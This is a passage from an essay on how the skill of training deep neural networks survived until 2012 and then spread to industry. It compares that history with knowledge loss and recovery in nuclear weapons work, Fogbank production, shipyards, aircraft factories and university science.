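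Experts took some time to accept this. In the preface to the second edition, dated September 2012, Montavon and colleagues still wrote that researchers often preferred pretraining to older ways of preventing memorisation. Bengio's chapter in the same book also recommended it. The following month, AlexNet won its contest without pretraining.

### Ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan and colleagues, who worked with Schmidhuber in Lugano, had already shown in 2010 that a deep network did not need pretraining. They asked whether deep networks trained by plain backpropagation failed or just needed more time. To find out, they trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers on the MNIST digits, using one graphics card in a desktop computer.

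Their best network had five hidden layers, shrinking from 2,500 units to 500. It had about 12 million weights, roughly 200 times as many as LeCun's 1998 network. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, and its second choice was correct for 30 of them. The best earlier results were 0.39%, for a convolutional network with pretraining, and 0.40%, for one without. A year later the group reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

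They avoided memorisation by changing the training images. Before each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit to imitate the variation in handwriting, so the network was rarely trained on the same image twice. The 0.35% error therefore isn't directly comparable with the 1% of Salakhutdinov's network, which was trained on unaltered images. The comparison with the convolutional networks is fairer, because the one with an error of 0.40% also used warped images.

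Training took 114.5 hours on the graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor, so the same run would have taken about six months on the main processor. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested networks on these digits in the 1990s, so the run would have taken about ten years then. Regardless of what they knew, the survivors could not have carried out this experiment during the winter.

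Cireşan and colleagues reasonably concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, but their plain backpropagation still used a good deal of preserved know-how. They used the scaled tanh unit from LeCun's 1998 work, inputs from −1 to 1, and a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.001 to 0.000001. They also drew their starting weights uniformly from the range −0.05 to 0.05, without giving a reason. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, weights from that range multiply the scale of a linear signal by 0.91, so the signal would keep nearly half its scale after eight such layers. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, it would keep only one ten-thousandth.

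### What was necessary, unread or mistaken

The Lugano experiment shows which knowledge deep networks needed and which only helped for a time. The survivors spent much of their effort between 2006 and 2010 on restricted Boltzmann machines and layer-by-layer pretraining, but by 2012 the leading image networks no longer needed either. Pretraining may have helped mainly by persuading researchers to try deep networks again. The necessary knowledge was much smaller in scope. It consisted of backpropagation, sensible scales for the inputs and starting weights, a suitable learning rate and a way to avoid memorisation, and most of this was in the 1998 book.

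Many researchers seem either not to have read that book closely or not to have noticed which parts mattered. In a post to an online group, Chintala (2014), who worked on Torch, described retraining a version of AlexNet from scratch. Krizhevsky had started with weights of standard deviation 0.01 and needed 90 passes through the data. With what Chintala took to be the 1998 starting weights, the network reached the same error in 50 passes. He could also remove a type of normalisation layer without making the results worse. Krizhevsky worked in one of the best laboratories in the field, yet he could have saved nearly half his training time with a rule that LeCun and his colleagues had published long before.

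Hinton gives the same value, 0.01, in his guide. It is sensible there because the program trains each restricted Boltzmann machine separately, so the shrinkage doesn't build up from layer to layer. Whether or not Krizhevsky took the number from the guide, it was part of the Toronto laboratory's tradition. Advice that suits the networks a laboratory is used to training can be poor for a different kind of network.

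In the discussion under Chintala's post, a reader named Sander Dieleman said he had checked Torch's code and found that it did not follow the 1998 rule. The code drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, the range Glorot and Bengio had criticised in 2010, which made them too small by a factor of √3. Chintala replied that this had apparently been a bug, but that the developers had left it in because it worked slightly better in practice. Dieleman wanted to know why, but nobody in the discussion had a definite answer.

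Dieleman had a similar puzzle. His best network for a competition to classify galaxies used improvised starting weights, and when he replaced them with standard ones, the results got worse. He could not work out what was special about the originals. Anyone could copy his weights, so this was not tacit knowledge in the usual sense. An archive could preserve them, but not an explanation of why they helped, because even Dieleman did not have one.

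Other tricks did become explicit. Dieleman had learned from experience to multiply the starting weights by √2 in networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero, because about half of the units are off at the start. Andrew Saxe, who had studied the mathematics of deep networks, joined the discussion and gave the same figure from theory. Another participant, Eric Battenberg, had asked about starting weights a couple of months earlier and wished someone had pointed him to Saxe's paper then.

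Some of the preserved know-how was wrong, or more limited than its users thought. According to Gradient Flow, Sutskever and a colleague had recipes for networks of about ten layers. The reasoning came loosely from neuroscience, since a brain cell can fire about ten times in the tenth of a second that people need to recognise an object. By 2014 leading image networks had more than 20 layers. Glorot and Bengio's advice to avoid sigmoid units with small random weights was sound, but the weights were part of the problem. Yilmaz and Poli later found that sigmoid networks train well if the starting weights have a suitable negative average (*Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function*).

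The hardest thing to replace was probably the ability Hinton described to trace a failure back to the decision that caused it. Most of the vision researcher's colleagues could have looked up the 1998 rules, but they had little reason to think their networks failed because of a few numbers. Researchers in the five laboratories had seen deep networks work, so when one didn't, they checked the settings before giving up on the method.

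## How a few dozen people spread the skill, 2009 to 2015

Speech recognition was the first large industry to adopt deep networks. Deng (2015) wrote in *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* that by 2009 speech researchers had collected more labelled data than any other discipline, but the industry was still looking for a method that met its needs. Slides from Microsoft Research (2013) describe more than ten years without improvement. Hinton's students had a method that kept improving with more data, and they brought it to the companies mostly by working there for a summer.

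### The speech project at Microsoft

A speech recogniser of that time searched for the words W that made p(O|W) × p(W) as large as possible, where O is the recorded sound. A language model supplied p(W), the probability that somebody would say those words. An acoustic model supplied p(O|W), the probability that those words would produce that sound. It cut the sound into short overlapping frames and compared each frame x with thousands of possible states s, each a fragment of a speech sound. It usually described each state with a mixture of bell curves.

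A neural network does the reverse, taking a frame and giving the probability of each state, p(s|x). Bayes' rule converts one into the other: p(x|s) = p(s|x)p(x)/p(s). For a given frame, p(x) is the same for every state, so the recogniser can ignore it, and p(s) comes from counting how often each state occurs in the training data. A company could therefore replace the acoustic model with a neural network and keep nearly all its other software.

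Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, had studied neural networks in the early 1990s and then moved to other models. In 2009 Hinton and two students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, trained a deep network on TIMIT, a small set of recordings that researchers use to test the recognition of single speech sounds. Vanhoucke (2013), a Google researcher, said in the talk *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* that Deng reviewed their paper, didn't believe a word of it, and asked for tables showing which sounds the network had confused. The story is second-hand, but Microsoft did later study the network's errors closely. The network did much better than Deng's own model on most sounds other than short vowels, where it did badly because it processed 11 to 25 frames of audio at once.

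According to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013), the network that Hinton and the two students worked on in 2009 did slightly better than the best earlier system on TIMIT, a test of recognizing single sounds. That suggests a more modest result than the one Cade Metz describes in a quote in Communications of the ACM, where they took a few months to match a system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. A good score on single sounds did not guarantee a good commercial product. Still, the earlier system was a research model of Deng's, and he had been developing models of that general kind since the 1990s, so the newcomers to speech had caught up almost at once.

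The big improvement came in 2010 and depended on both Toronto and Microsoft. Dahl arrived at Microsoft as an intern in June. His colleague Dong Yu said in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) that Dahl brought "strong experience in training DNNs" (deep neural networks). Yu proposed that the network should choose among the thousands of sound fragments that Microsoft's recogniser already used, instead of the 30 or so basic sounds of English. On spoken web searches, the combined system made over 16% fewer errors than the best conventional one. Yu's design was originally intended in part, Deng recalled, to save the industry's investment in its existing software, which a student in Toronto would probably not have considered.

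### IBM and Google

Over the summers of 2010 and 2011, Mohamed went to IBM and another of Hinton's students, Navdeep Jaitly, went to Google. Jaitly and the Google team cut the word error rate by 10% in three months. In August 2012, Vanhoucke's *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* announced that Android phones were using a neural network to recognise speech, with over 20% fewer errors. Microsoft had already put one into its service for searching audio and video, which Knies's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* called the first commercial product of its kind.

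The three companies and the Toronto group then published a joint overview, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Its eleven authors were Hinton, the three interns and seven industrial speech researchers. One experienced student had been enough to get a team started at each company.

The change also made some older skills much less valuable. Speech teams had become expert at adapting a recogniser to each speaker's voice. By 2013 adaptation still cut errors by as much as 32% in small networks, but by only 5% in one with 60 million weights. Vanhoucke greeted the decline of speaker adaptation with "Good riddance!" His own thesis had been about improving the bell-curve models, and he put "sigh" beside it on a slide.

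Google had a second group under Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers. Andrew Ng, an early member of the Canadian programme, joined it from Stanford, and LeCun's former student Ranzato also joined. *Mr. Robot* (Onstad, 2018) recounts how the group used 16,000 processors to train a network on frames from YouTube videos, and how the network learned to recognise cats without labels. Dean had some background in the field, having written his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks on parallel computers, a subject he discussed with Hinton in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025).

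### AlexNet and the sale of DNNresearch

Image recognition followed in 2012. In 2007, Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, had begun building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. She later ran an annual contest on a subset of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner was barely better than the first, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

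Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first five guesses included the right answer for 85% of the test images, ten percentage points more than the previous year's winner. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for computer games, in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house (TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*). The design was close to LeCun's convolutional networks of the 1990s, but AlexNet had 60 million weights and constants, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network.

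The Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for the work, according to Technology Times. He instead formed a company, DNNresearch, with his two students. It had three employees and no products. That December he auctioned it by e-mail from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up, all bid. Google won at $44 million, nearly $15 million per employee. In *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, Metz (2021) treats the sale as the start of the industry's race.

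Facebook set up its own group in September 2013 and hired LeCun to run it. It also hired Rob Fergus, his colleague at New York University. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for more than $400 million. Bengio told MIT Technology Review (*Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, 2014) that about a dozen of DeepMind's 50 or so staff were experts in deep learning, and that this was probably the main reason for the purchase.

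### How many people seeded the companies

The table lists people who had trained neural networks in a university group before they joined or visited each company.

| Company | People | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hinton, Dahl | 2009 to 2010 |
| IBM | Mohamed | 2010 to 2011 |
| Google | Jaitly, Ng, Ranzato, then Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever | 2011 to 2013 |
| Facebook | LeCun, Fergus | 2013 |
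| DeepMind | About 12, by Bengio's estimate | By January 2014 |

That makes ten named people and about a dozen others. The true number must be higher, since the companies also hired less famous students, but it was probably in the dozens. Bengio put the number of deep learning experts worldwide at about 50 in early 2014, many of them graduate students.

In Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a figure that seems to contradict this. He said Microsoft alone had gone from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years, and would have had more if it could have found them. Presumably Lee counted everyone who did the work, while Bengio counted only those who could lead it. University groups could not have supplied so many people, since Sutskever remembered about ten students in Hinton's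 laboratory in the 2000s. Most of Microsoft's 70 had probably switched from other work.

### How fast newcomers learned

The best-documented newcomer is Frank Seide, a speech researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia. He heard Yu present the work with Dahl in October 2010 and asked to join. His team adapted the existing training program to handle more than 300 hours of recorded telephone calls. A training run took about 20 days, and he was so impatient that he tested the latest version of the network every few hours. The finished system got 18.5% of words wrong, a third fewer than a leading conventional system. He presented the result in August 2011, at most ten months after he started.

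Vanhoucke was a convert whose team ran its first experiments with Jaitly in the summer of 2011. Three years later he was one of nine authors of the Google network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. It misclassified 6.7% of images on the five-guess measure, compared with AlexNet's 16.4%. Another of the nine, Dumitru Erhan, had given a talk at the Canadian summer school in 2007.

These cases suggest that a good engineer needed a few months to apply the method and perhaps two or three years to help improve it. But the cases are favourable, because Seide and Vanhoucke already knew speech recognition thoroughly, had powerful computers, and started with either a working program or help from someone who had trained such networks. Teams that tried deep networks and gave up did not publicise it. In 2013 Deng and colleagues still called the "considerable skill and experience" needed to choose settings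 a major barrier, and recommended programs that search for good settings automatically.

### Teaching and shared code

By 2013, researchers who had been won over to deep networks were teaching others to use them. Deng, who had doubted the method four years earlier, gave a course on it that July at a summer school for signal processing researchers in China, starting from the basics (Deng, 2013, *Deep Speech Recognition*). His students could learn the method without meeting anyone from Toronto.

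Hinton's own course went online in 2012 through Coursera, a company Ng had co-founded. An online course can reach far more people than a summer school, and a lecturer can include tricks that would never appear in a research paper. But students couldn't bring Hinton a network that wouldn't train, so an internship was probably still a much better way to learn to diagnose failures.

Shared software also helped. Conventional speech systems had become so elaborate that Vanhoucke called them a "huge barrier to entry". In 2013 he told academic researchers that they could compete again, because a free toolkit called Kaldi gave them a good basic system to build on. By 2015 Facebook's laboratory and DeepMind, which had the world's two largest concentrations of deep learning researchers, were using the same code base. In *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, Cho (2015) expected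 this to speed up both laboratories but was less sure that it would help universities.

The companies' hiring could have left nobody to train the next generation. Hinton kept his post in Toronto while working part-time for Google. Bengio stayed in Montreal, saying that ten times the salary wouldn't make him happier. He planned to increase his graduate students from four to 15 in 2014. Companies were giving him grants because they had realised they would soon run out of people to hire.

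### What held the revival back until 2012

Hinton, quoted by Deep Dojo, says neural networks took off because of better hardware, more data and "a slight improvement in the techniques", and he seems right to list them in that order.

Vanhoucke estimated that Google's experiment of summer 2011 would have taken a year on an ordinary processor, too long for an internship. Understanding AI estimates that graphics cards trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than a processor would have. That may be too high, since Cireşan and colleagues measured a speedup of about 40 times with one card in 2010. But even at that rate, two cards could do in a week what would take a processor about a year and a half. The processors LeCun used in the 1990s were far slower.

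The images were just as hard to get. Li and a student calculated that hiring undergraduates to label ImageNet would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two years by using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, which had not existed a few years earlier.

More data also reduced the skill required, so a laboratory in 2012 could get better results than one in 1995 with less expertise. Vanhoucke pointed out that a network trained on plenty of data has little chance to memorise its examples, so a team can get good results without tuning the settings much. Deng likewise noticed at Microsoft that the starting weights needed less care when the training sets were larger.

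The improvements in technique were small but useful. AlexNet used units that turn negative numbers into zero, which learn much faster than S-shaped ones but also start memorising the training data sooner. To prevent that, AlexNet used dropout, a method from Hinton's group that switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others.

Before about 2009, preserved skill could not have produced AlexNet, however much of it there was. The survivors' expertise could affect only how soon somebody used the new hardware and data once both existed. In image recognition, that took about two years. ImageNet held its first contest in 2010, and the model of graphics card that Krizhevsky used went on sale late that year.

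### Whether outsiders would have rebuilt the skill

If only the Toronto laboratory had closed around 2000, the groups in Lugano and New York, which were training similar networks, would probably have produced something like AlexNet not much later. A better test of how much the surviving expertise mattered is to suppose that every neural network laboratory had closed.

Outsiders would probably have recovered the skill within a few years. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and the 1998 training rules were all in print. ImageNet and CUDA would have existed anyway, because Li and NVIDIA weren't thinking about neural networks when they created them. People like Deng and Dean had known the older networks and could have returned to them. The speech industry was looking for new ideas, and 11 teams entered the first ImageNet contest. Several people had also invented backpropagation independently,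 at a time when hardly anyone was interested.

Events between 2009 and 2012 suggest the opposite. In 2009, Hinton told an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy NVIDIA cards. But downloads of NVIDIA's CUDA software peaked that year and fell for the next three, and no other team entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest before his team did. The outsiders had the data, affordable cards and a public recommendation, but they still used support vector machines. Li remembered thinking of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

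The fast learning at Microsoft and Google is weaker evidence than it seems that outsiders could have learned the skill on their own, because Dahl and Jaitly were there to help. Seide also knew before he started that the method worked. Someone who didn't know this would have had to persist through bad early results. The first speech network only just beat Deng's model, and Deng and colleagues admitted that its recipe contained "a lot of intuitive guesses", which they could not test one by one because training was so slow. With slightly worse guesses, the network would have lost, and a speech researcher would have had little reason to try again.

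Outsiders would probably have succeeded too, but later, and three to five years is a reasonable guess for the delay. Even the survivors took four years, from 2006 to 2010, to get from layer-by-layer pretraining to training deep networks by plain backpropagation, although for part of that time they were also waiting for faster hardware. Outsiders would first have had to overcome their own disbelief. Cheaper computing would have helped them. If the computing power that a given sum bought doubled every two years, after five years a laboratory could afford between five and six times as many training runs, and could find by trial and error some of what Dahl knew from experience.

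The delay could also have been shorter, because so many people were able to try. Hinton joked that his group had paid for AlexNet's graphics cards and Krizhevsky's parents had paid for the electricity.

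## What happened in other fields when work stopped

The guess that outsiders would have needed three to five years to rebuild the skill of training deep networks comes from a single field where some laboratories never closed, which is too little evidence to show how fast unused expertise decays. Sociologists and economists have looked for such decay in weapons laboratories, aircraft factories, shipyards and universities. Their results differ widely, mainly because it is hard to separate forgetting from the other problems that arise when work stops and restarts.

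### Nuclear weapons and "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if a generation passed without bomb designers, building the atomic bomb again would partly mean reinventing it. They therefore disagreed with the common belief that the bomb can't be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. They also thought a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of the same loss of expertise, even without disarmament.

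MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American design laboratories. The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they were emphatic that human judgement was still needed, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of the argument. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast as people retired.

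In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis writes that there were only 50 weapons designers even at the height of the Cold War, and that an excellent astrophysicist takes roughly ten years to become a good one. Bengio also counted about 50 deep learning experts in early 2014, but newcomers to that field learned much faster.

The designers had an interest in saying that nobody could replace them, because the Cold War had just ended and their laboratories had to justify their budgets. But Dennis's article also reports that between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests checked the simulation programs rather than a particular weapon, and that designers were often happy with a result within 25% of the prediction. This supports the designers' claim, since with errors that large somebody had to judge when to trust the programs.

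The historical evidence is harder to interpret. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans to build a bomb, even with help from scientists who had worked on the original. But the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so the four years can't show how long it took to relearn the designers' skill.

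Livermore's early history avoids that problem, because the laboratory was in the same country as Los Alamos and had access to all its written knowledge. The government founded it in 1952, and its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, but he also points out that the Livermore designers had deliberately avoided Los Alamos's methods, so the failures don't prove that they would have struggled to copy a Los Alamos design.

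### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret experiment at Livermore in the 1960s seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi. American officials wanted to know how easily another country could build nuclear weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about how nuclear weapons worked to design one from unclassified sources. They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer later told them that it would have worked, with an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima's.

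When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to experienced designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists received no advice, but they did get reliable answers from people with the design experience they were meant to work without. A country whose designers had all died would have to find those answers by testing. The experiment also ended with a design on paper, so it provides little evidence about the skills needed to manufacture a weapon.

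One of the three thought their big advantage over the original inventors was that "we knew it could work". Frank Seide had the same advantage when he took up deep networks at Microsoft. The knowledge that a method can work would survive almost any downturn.

The experiment and the interviews conflict less than they seem to. MacKenzie and Spinardi had accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument about judgement applied mainly to the refined weapons of the later Cold War. A field that restarts from its written record may therefore recover its early results fairly quickly but take much longer to recover its most advanced ones.

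Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop illicit weapons programmes, but that they will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed to make centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves until the engineers traced the fault to how technicians were handling the parts. Carrigan estimates that this probably delayed them by weeks. A programme that had to rediscover fifty such details one after another could take years longer.

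Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the argument to disarmament policy and lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The others include materials, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons, so even in this account, lost skill is only one obstacle to a restart.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost knowledge in American weapons work involved making a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The government made it until about the end of the 1980s, then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and factories, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

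According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot facility. It is unusual to lose documents, people and equipment at about the same time.

NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, two and a half years before it needed to finish the first warhead, and to spend two of those years relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot facility. The agency considered an easier substitute but rejected it because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against making that assumption.

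The plant opened about a year late. The pilot facility lost its funding in 2003 and got only some of it back in 2004. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches, and a crash programme called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby for a year, including keeping its technicians in practice.

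Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that "we forgot how to make fogbank" (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*). NNSA denied this in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency said it had never lost the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting complex production from nothing, but it admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had made the job harder.

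The denial is hard to accept in full. A 2009 article in Los Alamos's own journal, cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, disclosed that NNSA had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material. According to the journal article, the new batches failed because the original process had depended on an impurity in a raw material, and modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they thought they were doing might not have helped. Collins found the same kind of ignorance among the laser builders.

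But forgetting did not cause the whole year's delay. GAO pointed out that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the programme was delayed, and it blamed the late opening on an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA said it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008, about two years after the plant opened. Its original estimate of two years to relearn the process was therefore about right.

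### Forgetting rates in factories

Factories are better places to measure forgetting, because they make the same thing repeatedly and record how much labour each unit takes. Engineers have known since 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft falls as a factory gains experience. A common rule of thumb was a 20% fall each time total output doubled. That rule gives an aircraft built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month, which can't be right if most of the workers have changed since then.

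Economists allow for forgetting by treating experience as a stock that shrinks over time:

E(next) = δE(now) + new output

Here E is the stock of experience, measured in units of output, and δ is the share that survives from one period to the next. The forgetting rate is 1 − δ. If δ is 1, nothing is lost and experience equals total output.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this method to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production disappears rapidly. They estimated δ at about 0.75 a month, which would leave 3% of the original experience after a year without production. They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the outset, so some knowledge had passed between yards. But once a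 yard was running, it seemed to gain no further knowledge from the others.

The Lockheed L-1011 airliner was an even better test, because its production rate varied so much. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, at rates from four to 42 a year. For *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard obtained the company's records of the labour that went into each plane. At first, the hours per plane fell along the usual learning curve. The 112th plane, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then air travel slumped, Lockheed cut production, and the hours per plane began to rise. They were still rising when output recovered, and reached a new peak in 1980.

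A model in which nothing is forgotten fitted the first 112 planes well but not the later ones. When Benkard let experience decay, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters. The best estimate was that the company kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, so about 61% survived a year without new production.

"Forgetting" may be a misleading word for this, because perhaps no individual forgot anything. Lockheed laid people off in the slump and could not always get the same people back. Its contract with the machinists' union made matters worse by letting senior workers take better jobs when they opened up and displace junior workers when the company made cuts. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs that were new to them. Some workers probably did lose some skill, though, because they spent up to four weeks on a single assembly and so repeated each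 task infrequently.

Experience also carried over only partly to a new product. In 1978 Lockheed started building a shorter version of the plane in the same factories, with the same workforce. Benkard estimated that experience with one version counted for only about 70% as much on the other, so the first shorter plane would have needed about 25% more labour than a standard one.

### An example with Benkard's figures

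Suppose a factory has built two planes a month for many years. Its experience, E, settles where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. With δ = 0.96, that is 2 ÷ 0.04, or 50 planes. In Benkard's preferred model, labour per plane is proportional to E^(−0.63). The table shows what happens if the factory stops for a year and then resumes at the same rate.

| Time | Experience, in planes | Labour per plane (before the stop = 1) |
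|---|---|---|
| Just before the stop | 50 | 1.00 |
| After a year without production | 30.6 | 1.36 |
| One year after restarting | 38.1 | 1.19 |
| Three years after restarting | 45.5 | 1.06 |

The factory loses experience faster than it regains it. Three years after restarting from a one-year stop, it still needs 6% more labour than before the stop. It could recover sooner by building more planes each month, since experience comes from output.

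The formula gives absurd results over long periods. After eight years without production, it would leave the factory with less than one plane's worth of experience and predict that the next plane would take more labour than the first, even though the company still has the drawings, the tools and some of its engineers. A constant forgetting rate may describe the first year or two fairly well, when people are leaving, but some knowledge must last much longer. So it would be a mistake to apply 0.96 a month to a ten-year plateau in AI, where it would leave less than 1% of the field's experience.

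### Doubts about the estimates

Later work has cast doubt on both the shipyard and the aircraft results. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting in the wartime yards, possibly none. With these fuller records, Thompson could account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours, and if a model leaves out the switch, the extra hours can look like forgetting.

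The same yards may also have learned less than people thought. Thompson's earlier article, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), found that the estimated rate of learning changed once the calculation included investment in new equipment. Some of the productivity gains also came at the expense of quality. Economists can't accurately measure the loss of experience if they attribute to experience gains that came from new equipment or lower quality.

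Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, made a similar objection to the Lockheed study. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, in the 1980s, and knew that a production line can slow down for many reasons. For example, parts may run short, or an airline with a grounded plane may demand a replacement part from an unfinished one. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that a model with these disruptions and strikes matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 very closely without including organisational forgetting. When the three economists applied the model to the L-1011, forgetting became less important there too.

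But they had no figures on parts shortages at Lockheed, so they used a substitute measure. Benkard had also considered one of their explanations, a strike at the end of 1977. He rejected it because output was already very low by then and costs in the later period peaked more than two years after the strike. Neither side had enough data to settle the question.

Kleiner and colleagues also looked at costs just before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. They took this as evidence against large losses, but a strike differs from a slump because the same workers come back afterwards. In these strikes, supervisors and managers had also kept the lines going. Benkard's explanation depends on people leaving and not coming back. The two results are compatible if most of the damage comes from workers dispersing rather than from the pause itself.

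The published estimates of the annual loss therefore range from zero to 97%. Thompson's seems the most reliable for the shipyards because it uses better records. Lockheed's true rate was probably lower than Benkard's estimate of 39% a year, but a rate of zero would be surprising given how many people changed jobs.

### Scientists, workers and buildings

Unlike research, assembling aircraft is repetitive. Some studies of scientists are closer to the case of AI, although they measure publications, careers or wages instead of skill.

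*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how German and Austrian university science departments fared after the Nazi government dismissed many of their scientists, mostly because they were Jewish, and after Allied bombers later destroyed many of their buildings. Departments differed in how many scientists they lost and how much bomb damage they suffered, so Waldinger could estimate the two effects separately. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later.

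The damage was greatest where the government had dismissed leading scientists, because they had attracted other good ones. Departments could fill the vacant posts, but the replacements tended to be weaker, as did later applicants. The winter in neural networks was milder, since Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all kept or found posts where they could recruit students.

Waldinger's study measures what the departments lost, however, and science as a whole lost less because many of the dismissed scientists resumed their work in Britain or the United States. A country or company can suffer permanent damage when its experts disperse, even if most of their expertise survives elsewhere, as AT&T did when members of its neural network group moved to NEC and New York University.

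When state funding for science collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, small grants helped keep scientists in research. The financier George Soros funded grants of $500 each for more than 28,000 scientists who had published a minimum number of papers. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ina Ganguli (2017) compared scientists just above that minimum with otherwise similar scientists just below it. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and made them more likely to stay in science.

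The programme cost about $14 million in grants. It was cheap because $500 bought a lot in Russia in the early 1990s and the scientists already had laboratories and training. A similar grant would hardly affect the career of an AI researcher whom a bank or software company wanted to hire. But the study suggests that support is most effective right after funding collapses, before people have settled into other work. The Canadian programme in neural networks, by contrast, began when the worst years were nearly over.

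Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons experts would sell their skills to countries such as Libya or North Korea, so they paid for projects to give them peaceful work. Carrigan found that these projects had made slow progress after fifteen years, and that the feared exodus never happened, although plenty of Soviet scientists moved to the West. Countries with new nuclear programmes rarely hired foreign experts for important work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Deep learning also spread through people working together, although in that case the experts travelled to the learners, with Toronto's students going to the companies.

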